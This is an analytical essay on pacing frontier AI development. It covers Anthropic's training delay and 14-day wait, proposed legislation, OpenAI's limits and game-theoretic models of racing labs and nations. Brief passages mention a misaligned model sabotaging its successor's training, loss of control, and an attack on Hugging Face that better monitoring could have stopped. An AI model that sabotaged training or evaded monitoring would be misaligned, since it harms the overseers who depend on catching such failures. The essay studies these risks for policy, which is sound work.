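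The evaluators found something important that readers of the public report couldn't have known, and Anthropic let them publish it, which counts against the idea that embedded evaluation is only for show. Gyges was still right about authority, though. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on it, but couldn't publish that evidence or decide what Anthropic should do about the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to see the redacted evidence.

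### What does a six-week delay buy?

Anthropic's delay differs from both of OpenAI's pauses because no accident prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Readers quickly asked whether the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. METR's staff could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's plans for its chips before and after the decision, if Anthropic let them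 publish the answer.

Even a real delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only two or three days, based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. He thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts, it can use better methods than it would have in November.

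The six-week figure measures the delay to the start of one training run, while Lifland's measures how much later AI reaches a dangerous level, possibly several models from now. Anthropic could gain six useful weeks to secure the next model's weights even if the delay hardly changes when the most dangerous models arrive.

### Fourteen days at a time

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of Claude, and that progress would halt completely during each 14-day wait. Under those assumptions, the policy would gain a total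 of 84 days.

In September, Amodei said that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's 84 days are 23% of one year and 12% of two. Each wait would have to last 61 days to gain a year over six generations, or 122 days to gain two years.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. By Häggström's method, this would gain roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations. But progress wouldn't really halt, because people and older models would keep working. Lifland's model allows for that:

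| Wait after each new model | Six generations, if all progress stops | Modeled delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Modeled delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 360–540 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The last two columns are medians of very wide ranges. The row for 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. On these figures, even the legal version falls well short of a year. Four weeks is useful if safety research is going well. It removes about one percentage point from a 20% risk if research halves that risk every year, but less than a fifth of a point if research cuts it by only a tenth each year.

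Häggström is therefore right that 14 days can't provide the time Amodei said was needed. In his essay, published two days before the criticism, Amodei doesn't claim that it can. He calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step" toward a speed limit. Lifland thinks the step is worth taking, partly because it will give Anthropic practice at this kind of pacing.

Competition is another reason to start small. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and each wait shortens that lead by its full length. Anthropic would still be ahead after six 14-day waits, but with 60-day waits it would lose its lead by the second model. Häggström doesn't accept this as an excuse. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's position makes sense only if the world would be in more danger with a rival in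 the lead, and a 14-day experiment can't show whether that is true.

The two-week wait also has a benefit not counted in the arithmetic: testing might catch a misaligned model before it can sabotage the training of its successor. For this purpose, whether the tests can finish in 14 days matters more than the total length of the waits. If evaluators keep finding serious problems in the third or fourth week, Anthropic should lengthen the wait.

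### Amodei's five principles for a law

The legislation that Amodei outlined on November 30 would make versions of these voluntary steps compulsory:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model's risks, including its alignment, monitoring and security, each time it began training the model or using it internally. It would also disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models.
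3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could judge whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit.** A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models until the waiting period was over. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.
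5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The outline fills the largest gap in the framework Anthropic published in June, which would not have let an agency stop a training run. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.

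Amodei also now favors giving states more freedom than Anthropic's June framework did, which would have let a federal law override state laws on the specific safety functions it covered. In November, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Under his plan, a company that obeyed the law could still be sued if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. These positions could cost Anthropic money, which makes it harder to dismiss the plan as an attempt to get rules that suit the company.

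The fifth principle would be the hardest to apply. Someone has to decide whether safeguards are good enough for a model that isn't fully trained, and the tests that Anthropic found inconclusive in February haven't become much easier to interpret. Lifland expects disputes over such judgments to be unavoidable, but he would still rather have the government make the judgments than the companies. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

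### The limits that OpenAI proposed

Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. They proposed two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

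To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model might score 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

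Perplexity is easy to measure, and auditors could compare companies by running every model on the same hidden text. But it is a poor guide to how far AI has surpassed people, because language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word. It could also leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan, hack or work in a team without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much more capable.

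OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold is more practical, since it would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin pointed out that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's principles, called them a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a company that has to prove its safeguards work could fail. Still, until someone chooses a number for the limit and someone to judge whether companies keep to it, the proposal has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing.

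### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The three other large American developers are harder to assess. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed a slower pace on September 12, but neither announced a training delay, a shelved model or a waiting period then. Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' statement in July, but Meta's leaders did not endorse Amodei's essay that day.

All three companies backed the White House accord. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An auditor might see only the documents a company chooses to hand over, so the pledge requires less than the employee-like access that OpenAI has promised and Anthropic has given METR.

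Any of the three may have delayed a run or held back a model without saying so. A secret delay could still make that company's models safer, but it wouldn't reassure rivals or give them a reason to slow down too.

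## Can rivals slow down together? Models and experiments of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what it would take for rivals to stop. Several other works that year addressed the same problem, for companies or for countries. Most are mathematical models, which can show what conditions would make restraint worthwhile but can't predict what OpenAI or China will do.

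### When two companies would pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the model closest to Amodei's proposal. Two identical firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Before any disaster, each firm earns more as it advances and less as its rival advances.

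In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing strategy", a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead chooses when to stop and let its rival draw level. Once level, both firms race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up.

This strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by abandoning it alone. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the monthly risk of disaster is λ whenever either firm is above the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they accept the risk λ. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

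- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit outweighs the danger, and either firm would abandon a joint slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace. But a firm that slows down alone loses ground, and its rival takes the frontier past the threshold anyway.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. A firm with a small lead would do better to stay at the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

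Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 4% and lowers its rival's by 3%, and safety rises half as fast as a firm can advance. The two limits are then 0.5% and 2% a month. If safety research speeds up to three-quarters of a firm's top speed, the limits fall to 0.25% and 1%, because the firms now gain less by racing.

Danger therefore helps the firms cooperate only when it threatens their own profits. The firms in this example would race at any risk below 0.5% a month, or almost 6% a year. If the disaster could kill everyone, most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to pace.

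In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Public commitments like those of September 2026 could help there, if rivals believe them. Pacing also has to start in time, because firms that are already far above the threshold keep racing. If they waited for safety to catch up, they would give up too much growth while still being exposed to the risk.

### What hidden progress does to a slowdown

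In the analysis so far, each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then let a firm hide its newest model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that secretly races for L months gains a lead of (1 − g)L months' progress, and keeps it even if its rival starts racing once it finds out.

Suppose the firms in the example above also discount future profits by 2% a month. At a disaster risk of 1% a month, they keep pacing if progress stays hidden for no more than about 24 months. At 0.6%, the limit is only about four and a half months, because pacing is barely better than racing and a small secret gain can tempt a firm to race. Above 2%, they keep pacing however long progress stays hidden.

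Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing internal progress. For this to work, rivals would have to learn roughly how capable a company's unreleased models are. An evaluator could probably report this without revealing methods that might speed up other developers. In the 2013 racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance of capabilities made a race safest, but the teams chose only once, so they couldn't use what they learned to respond to a rival's move.

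The model's least plausible assumption is that safety rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Anthropic moved staff to alignment work when it delayed training, which should speed up safety progress. But a pause could slow that progress if researchers need stronger models to learn more. In the model, both firms also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers have often been unable to tell whether an AI system is safe.

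### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company may hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because others would bear much of the harm, or because it wants to beat its rivals. The economist Li Gan separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three labs compete from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, so each month of delay reduces the risk.

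A lab accepts another month of delay only if this removes enough risk. With N labs, the amount it requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's chances of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. For three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, the total is about 8.3 percentage points:

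| Reason to hurry | Risk that a month's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| Profits are worth more if they come sooner | 0.25 points |
| Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds | 0.50 points |
| A head start improves the chance of winning the prize | 7.5 points |

Risk here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, which is close to a probability when it is small. If the labs set a common pace to maximize their joint profits, they would accept a month's delay even if it removed only 0.25 points of risk, because one of them would win the prize in any case and they would count all of the risk.

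Gan takes two starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The calculated outcomes are:

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
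| Separate choices, but no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the others cut capabilities research from 50% to just 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would achieve.

If labs don't count all the risk that their own research adds, removing the contest for the prize eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If they already count all of it, the contest accounts for only 39%. The share depends on which cause is removed first because the effects of the contest and the uncounted risk multiply each other. The average of the two shares is 65% when full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and it falls to 44% when that chance is 25%.

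These shares are less informative than they look, because nobody has measured how strong the contest is. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set the contest's strength high enough to produce that figure. A lab might spend that much because its leaders think the risk is far below 75%, and Gan would still attribute its haste to the prize. Comparing one lab's restraint with a common rule seems more useful, though the comparison depends on the same assumptions.

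Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Since each lab still gains as much from being early, the accord doesn't slow the race. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise the share used for capabilities research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%.

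That is still a large improvement for a voluntary pact, and it would probably be larger in reality. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they can move chips from customers to research at no cost. A real company would lose revenue by doing so and might not speed up as much.

### When a moratorium would serve two rival countries

No authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China, so each country has to find the rule worth keeping. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that each might do so if it is afraid enough of losing control of superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

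Each country either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races at a safety level of s = 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. When both do the same, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance from P to

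P / [P + (1 − P) × e^(−(1 − s)/σ)]

For equal rivals, Δ is zero and P is 50%. If σ is 0.1, the exponent is −0.15/0.1 = −1.5, and racing alone raises the chance of winning to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.223), or about 82%.

Whether that is worth the danger depends on the stakes. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The payoffs for equal rivals are then:

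| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | You race alone | Both race | You pause alone | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

A joint pause can last if C is above about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races, because racing too would raise the risk of catastrophe beyond what it can accept. Between those values, each country wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Halving the winner's advantage lowers the two thresholds to about 0.3 and 3.9.

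A government that regarded extinction as far worse than losing to its rival would put C well above 1.6. But it would also have to believe that racing carries a 15% risk. As with the two firms, a lower risk gives more reason to race, so at a 5% risk a joint pause requires C to be above about 2.9.

The model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be, because pausing in the model causes no delay. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk, and gets the full prize. This is closer to an agreement to build carefully than to a moratorium, in which both countries would give up the benefits for years and the technology might still be dangerous when they resumed. Including the harm from delay would lower the value of pausing together and raise the value of C at which the pause lasts.

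### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an online study that 340 people completed. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending at each further round.

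The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, but could then lose all earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%. They found practically no difference. In both groups, 56% of choices were unsafe (effect size −0.027 standard deviations, p = 0.84). A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict who would play unsafely either.

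The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than either of the other groups. But about 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the risk may not explain the whole difference.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would too were more than twice as high.

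The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the evidence that people copy a rival's risks. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with roughly 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). It also didn't hold after a player's own unsafe move.

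Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself increased unsafe play. The setback also hurt only the winner. People might be more careful when their decisions put the whole world at risk, or they might be tempted to leave the precautions to others.

In the follow-up *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models used a narrower range of strategies than people did. A small open-weight model, tested separately, recalled 97% of the rules but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Models that make such mistakes are a poor substitute for human participants, let alone for company leaders.

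### What an agreement has to verify, and how quickly

If people mostly respond to what they see a rival do, how soon they see it matters. In their earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh have two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first can't count on its rival following in time.

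An extension of the model adds the possibility that a rival would never stop, whatever happened. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first. Monitoring must be faster still to make an early stop sustainable again. Companies or countries could avoid some of this waiting by agreeing to stop on the same date. The model doesn't allow firms to resume, so it makes stopping look riskier than a temporary pause would be.

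Verification may also become harder during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so if the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips while they pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance if it secretly resumed. After a two-year pause, the follower could catch up in less than six months.

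With less time to respond, each country needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the countries also commit to safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

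These dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, and the 81% is based on the assumption that catching up takes 12 months. The general problem would remain with other figures as long as computing power kept growing. An agreement that also limited new chips should therefore last longer.

### More rivals and longer leads

Adding competitors makes restraint harder in most of these models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each new lab is another rival to beat, and each lab takes into account a smaller share of the total risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that consolidation would leave people better off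 in some circumstances.

Mergers would also concentrate power, which OpenAI's leaders regard as a danger in itself. Gan describes an alternative in which no lab has to merge. If all the labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies, though, publish late and keep much of their research private. Full publication would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI, so the plan is hardly practical for the most dangerous work.

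A long lead has mixed effects, but one benefit is that it gives the leader time to respond if the follower cheats. Gan calculates that if a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This supports the American strategy of restricting China's access to chips.

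But a lead also gives the follower more reason to cheat. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance of winning if both countries pause. By racing alone, the follower can raise its chance from 12% to 38%. With a winner-takes-all prize, the follower keeps to a joint pause only if C is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the follower races.

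These figures suggest that if the United States negotiates from far ahead, as Anthropic hopes, it would also have to offer China something for staying behind. If an agreement to share the benefits of AI halved the winner's advantage, the follower would keep to the pause at any C above about 1.3, even with the same lead.

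## How the risk a developer puts first shapes its strategy

In most of the models from 2026, a developer weighs the risk of one catastrophe against the value of winning. Real developers worry about several dangers at once, and a step that reduces one can increase another. The dangers differ in whose AI would cause the harm, whether one developer's caution makes it less likely, and whether delay helps.

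| Risk | Whose model causes the harm? | Does one developer's caution reduce it? | Does delay help or hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk | Any frontier developer's, including a careful one's | Yes for its own models; for others' only if they copy its methods | Helps if safety research uses the time and no careless rival gets there first |
| Misuse risk | Whichever capable model attackers can get | Yes, until an unguarded equivalent appears | Helps if governments and companies build defenses meanwhile |
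| State use by a rival power | One the rival builds, buys or steals | Good security does; slowing down doesn't | Hurts if only one side slows |
| State use at home | Any the government can obtain | Only while no other supplier will do the work | Helps if lawmakers set limits meanwhile |
| Economic disruption | Any developer's, working as intended | Hardly | A short delay changes little; a long one gives people time to adapt but postpones benefits |

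A developer has the most control over autonomy risk from its own models. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face whatever its rivals were doing. But if several companies have equally dangerous models, the least careful one can cause a catastrophe for everyone, so a careful company also needs its rivals to adopt its methods. Its rivals have some reason to do so, since nobody gains from losing control of an AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They argue that countries have the same incentive to share ways of aligning AI.

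With misuse, attackers choose the model, so a developer's safeguards lose much of their value once an unguarded one catches up.

State use has two rows because the danger can come from a rival government or from the developer's own. An American company doesn't weaken a Chinese competitor by training its next model more slowly, though it can make its own model weights harder to steal. In the United States, Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use, but other companies soon agreed to supply the Pentagon. Slowing development helps against domestic abuse only if legislators use the extra time to act.

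Economic disruption depends least on how careful any one developer is, because a safe, obedient model can replace workers as easily as a dangerous one. Employers aren't yet making full use of existing models, so a few months' delay would hardly change hiring. A delay of many years would let more people retire or retrain, but it would also postpone new medicines.

### When precautions conflict

A developer worried about misuse has good reason to keep its weights and its most dangerous findings secret. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge whether the company is losing control of its models. The redactions to METR's report on Anthropic had that effect. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to have a proper public debate about the risks. A reasonable compromise is to show independent evaluators everything and the public only their conclusions,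 provided people trust the evaluators.

A larger national lead allows more time for safety work, but it could also frighten a rival into attacking. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over this today. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. An attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. A lead would therefore be most provocative when a careful developer most wanted to use it for safety work.

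Even success at alignment can increase the risk of someone seizing power, because an obedient AI serves whoever runs it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to take over the country.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a developer's ranking of risks changes its decision. Suppose that if nobody slows down, there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 5% chance that an authoritarian state gains a lasting lead. If one American developer slows alone, the chance of losing control falls to 9%, but the chance of an authoritarian lead rises to 7%. If all the leading developers slow together, including the Chinese ones, both chances are 6%, since someone might still cheat.

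Slowing alone removes one point of the first risk and adds two points of the second, so it pays only if losing control is more than twice as bad as an authoritarian lead. Slowing together removes four points and adds one, so it pays unless the authoritarian lead is more than four times as bad. The table multiplies each chance by how bad the outcome is, scoring the milder outcome as 1:

| | Losing control is 3 times as bad | Equally bad | Authoritarian lead is 5 times as bad |
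|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| One developer slows alone | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| All slow together | 24 | 12 | 36 |

On these numbers, someone who wants a joint slowdown but not a unilateral one must think that losing control is between a quarter and twice as bad as an authoritarian lead. The last column is plausible. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

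People who agree on how bad each outcome would be can still disagree about how likely each one is. If one company slowed down and a less careful one took the lead, the chance of losing control might rise from 10% to 11%. Slowing alone would then be worse on both counts, so even someone who feared only loss of control would have reason to oppose it.

### Pacing

Amodei listed three risks in September: loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. But he thinks the danger of an authoritarian lead limits how far democracies can slow down, so he takes only small steps on his own. Altman and Brockman also put human control first, but they think competition protects against concentrated power, so they want limits that leave several developers in the field.

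Neither company wants a long halt. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company had no interest in a long pause and that Altman still meant to release Astra soon.

Pacing works only if a modest amount of extra time is enough to make very powerful AI safe. If alignment would take decades, an extra year or two of research only postpones the disaster. OpenAI's version also needs competition to spread power without making developers hurry, but most of the racing models suggest that competition would spread power and make developers hurry.

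### Stopping

Häggström doesn't think a modest slowdown can be enough. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He wrote that Amodei's September proposal was like slowing to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls the unilateral version of this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argues against it. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take the danger seriously should stop, their employees should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not they expect others to do the same.

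Alexander would also prefer a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen, and in that case he wants the most careful companies to be ahead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, adds that only a company with a lead can take burdensome precautions. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He expects that moderate versions of SURA would help even without a global pause, though he isn't sure.

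Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes one such version. A company stops its capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products, then resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. In the worked example, if the two harms are equally bad and the others follow with probability q, a company that stops and doesn't resume brings an average harm of 16(1 − q) + 12q. This is below the original 15 if q is above one-quarter. If the company resumes early enough to avoid four-fifths of the change in each risk, the 16 becomes 15.2, and stopping reduces the average harm if q is above only one-sixteenth. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to use ambiguous evidence to decide whether to resume, and that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

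Supporters of stopping also think an unnecessary stop would do comparatively little harm. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about a technology this useful. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) adds that developers can still build specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That would keep some of the medical benefits, though probably not those that depend on AI running whole research programs.

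ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to prevent superintelligence worldwide. *The Three Filters*, a personal essay by Amadori, a member of its staff, argues that most strategies end in war, extinction or eternal dictatorship. By this standard, better safeguards at the leading company aren't enough, because a plan to win the race carefully might avoid extinction but still give a rival reason to attack, or leave one government with permanent power.

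Häggström's argument that a company should stop for any chance of delaying the danger fails if rivals would reach the same point just as soon. ControlAI's position fails if governments can't enforce a worldwide limit, because a ban that only careful countries obeyed would leave development to the others.

### Plan A: a delay of ten years

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this strategy, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists its main methods as slower research, forced transparency at AI labs, and power spread across more companies and countries. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin.

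Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan ranks the dangers in this order: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and bioterrorism. He thinks unrestrained AI self-improvement makes all of the first three worse. Developers could lose control of their AI or, if they kept control, gain power over everyone else. China and Russia might fear that an American superintelligence would undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. A joint delay addresses all three dangers, which explains why the authors accept a ten-year delay.

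The plan does less to address the dangers lower on the list. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s. Spreading advanced AI across more companies and countries also gives attackers more places to find an unguarded model, so someone who considers misuse the top risk might object to that part of the plan.

Plan A depends on the United States and China reaching a deal they can verify and keeping it for about a decade. In Gan's example, an agreement collapsed after less than two years because both sides kept adding chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors who watched only large data centers would miss it.

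The timetable is a more immediate problem. In the scenario, presidential candidates debate the options in 2028 and the winner carries out the chosen policy, but by November 2026 the group's own forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo had already said in August that he expected superintelligence before 2030. He also somewhat regretted that the scenario contains so little American regulation before the deal, because he thinks strong rules at home would make a deal with China more likely.

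### Pressing ahead with light rules

David Sacks worries more about what regulation would do to American companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports his argument that a regulatory agency would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints." (The DMV issues driver's licenses in many American states.) Sacks also fears concentrated power. He says Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize."

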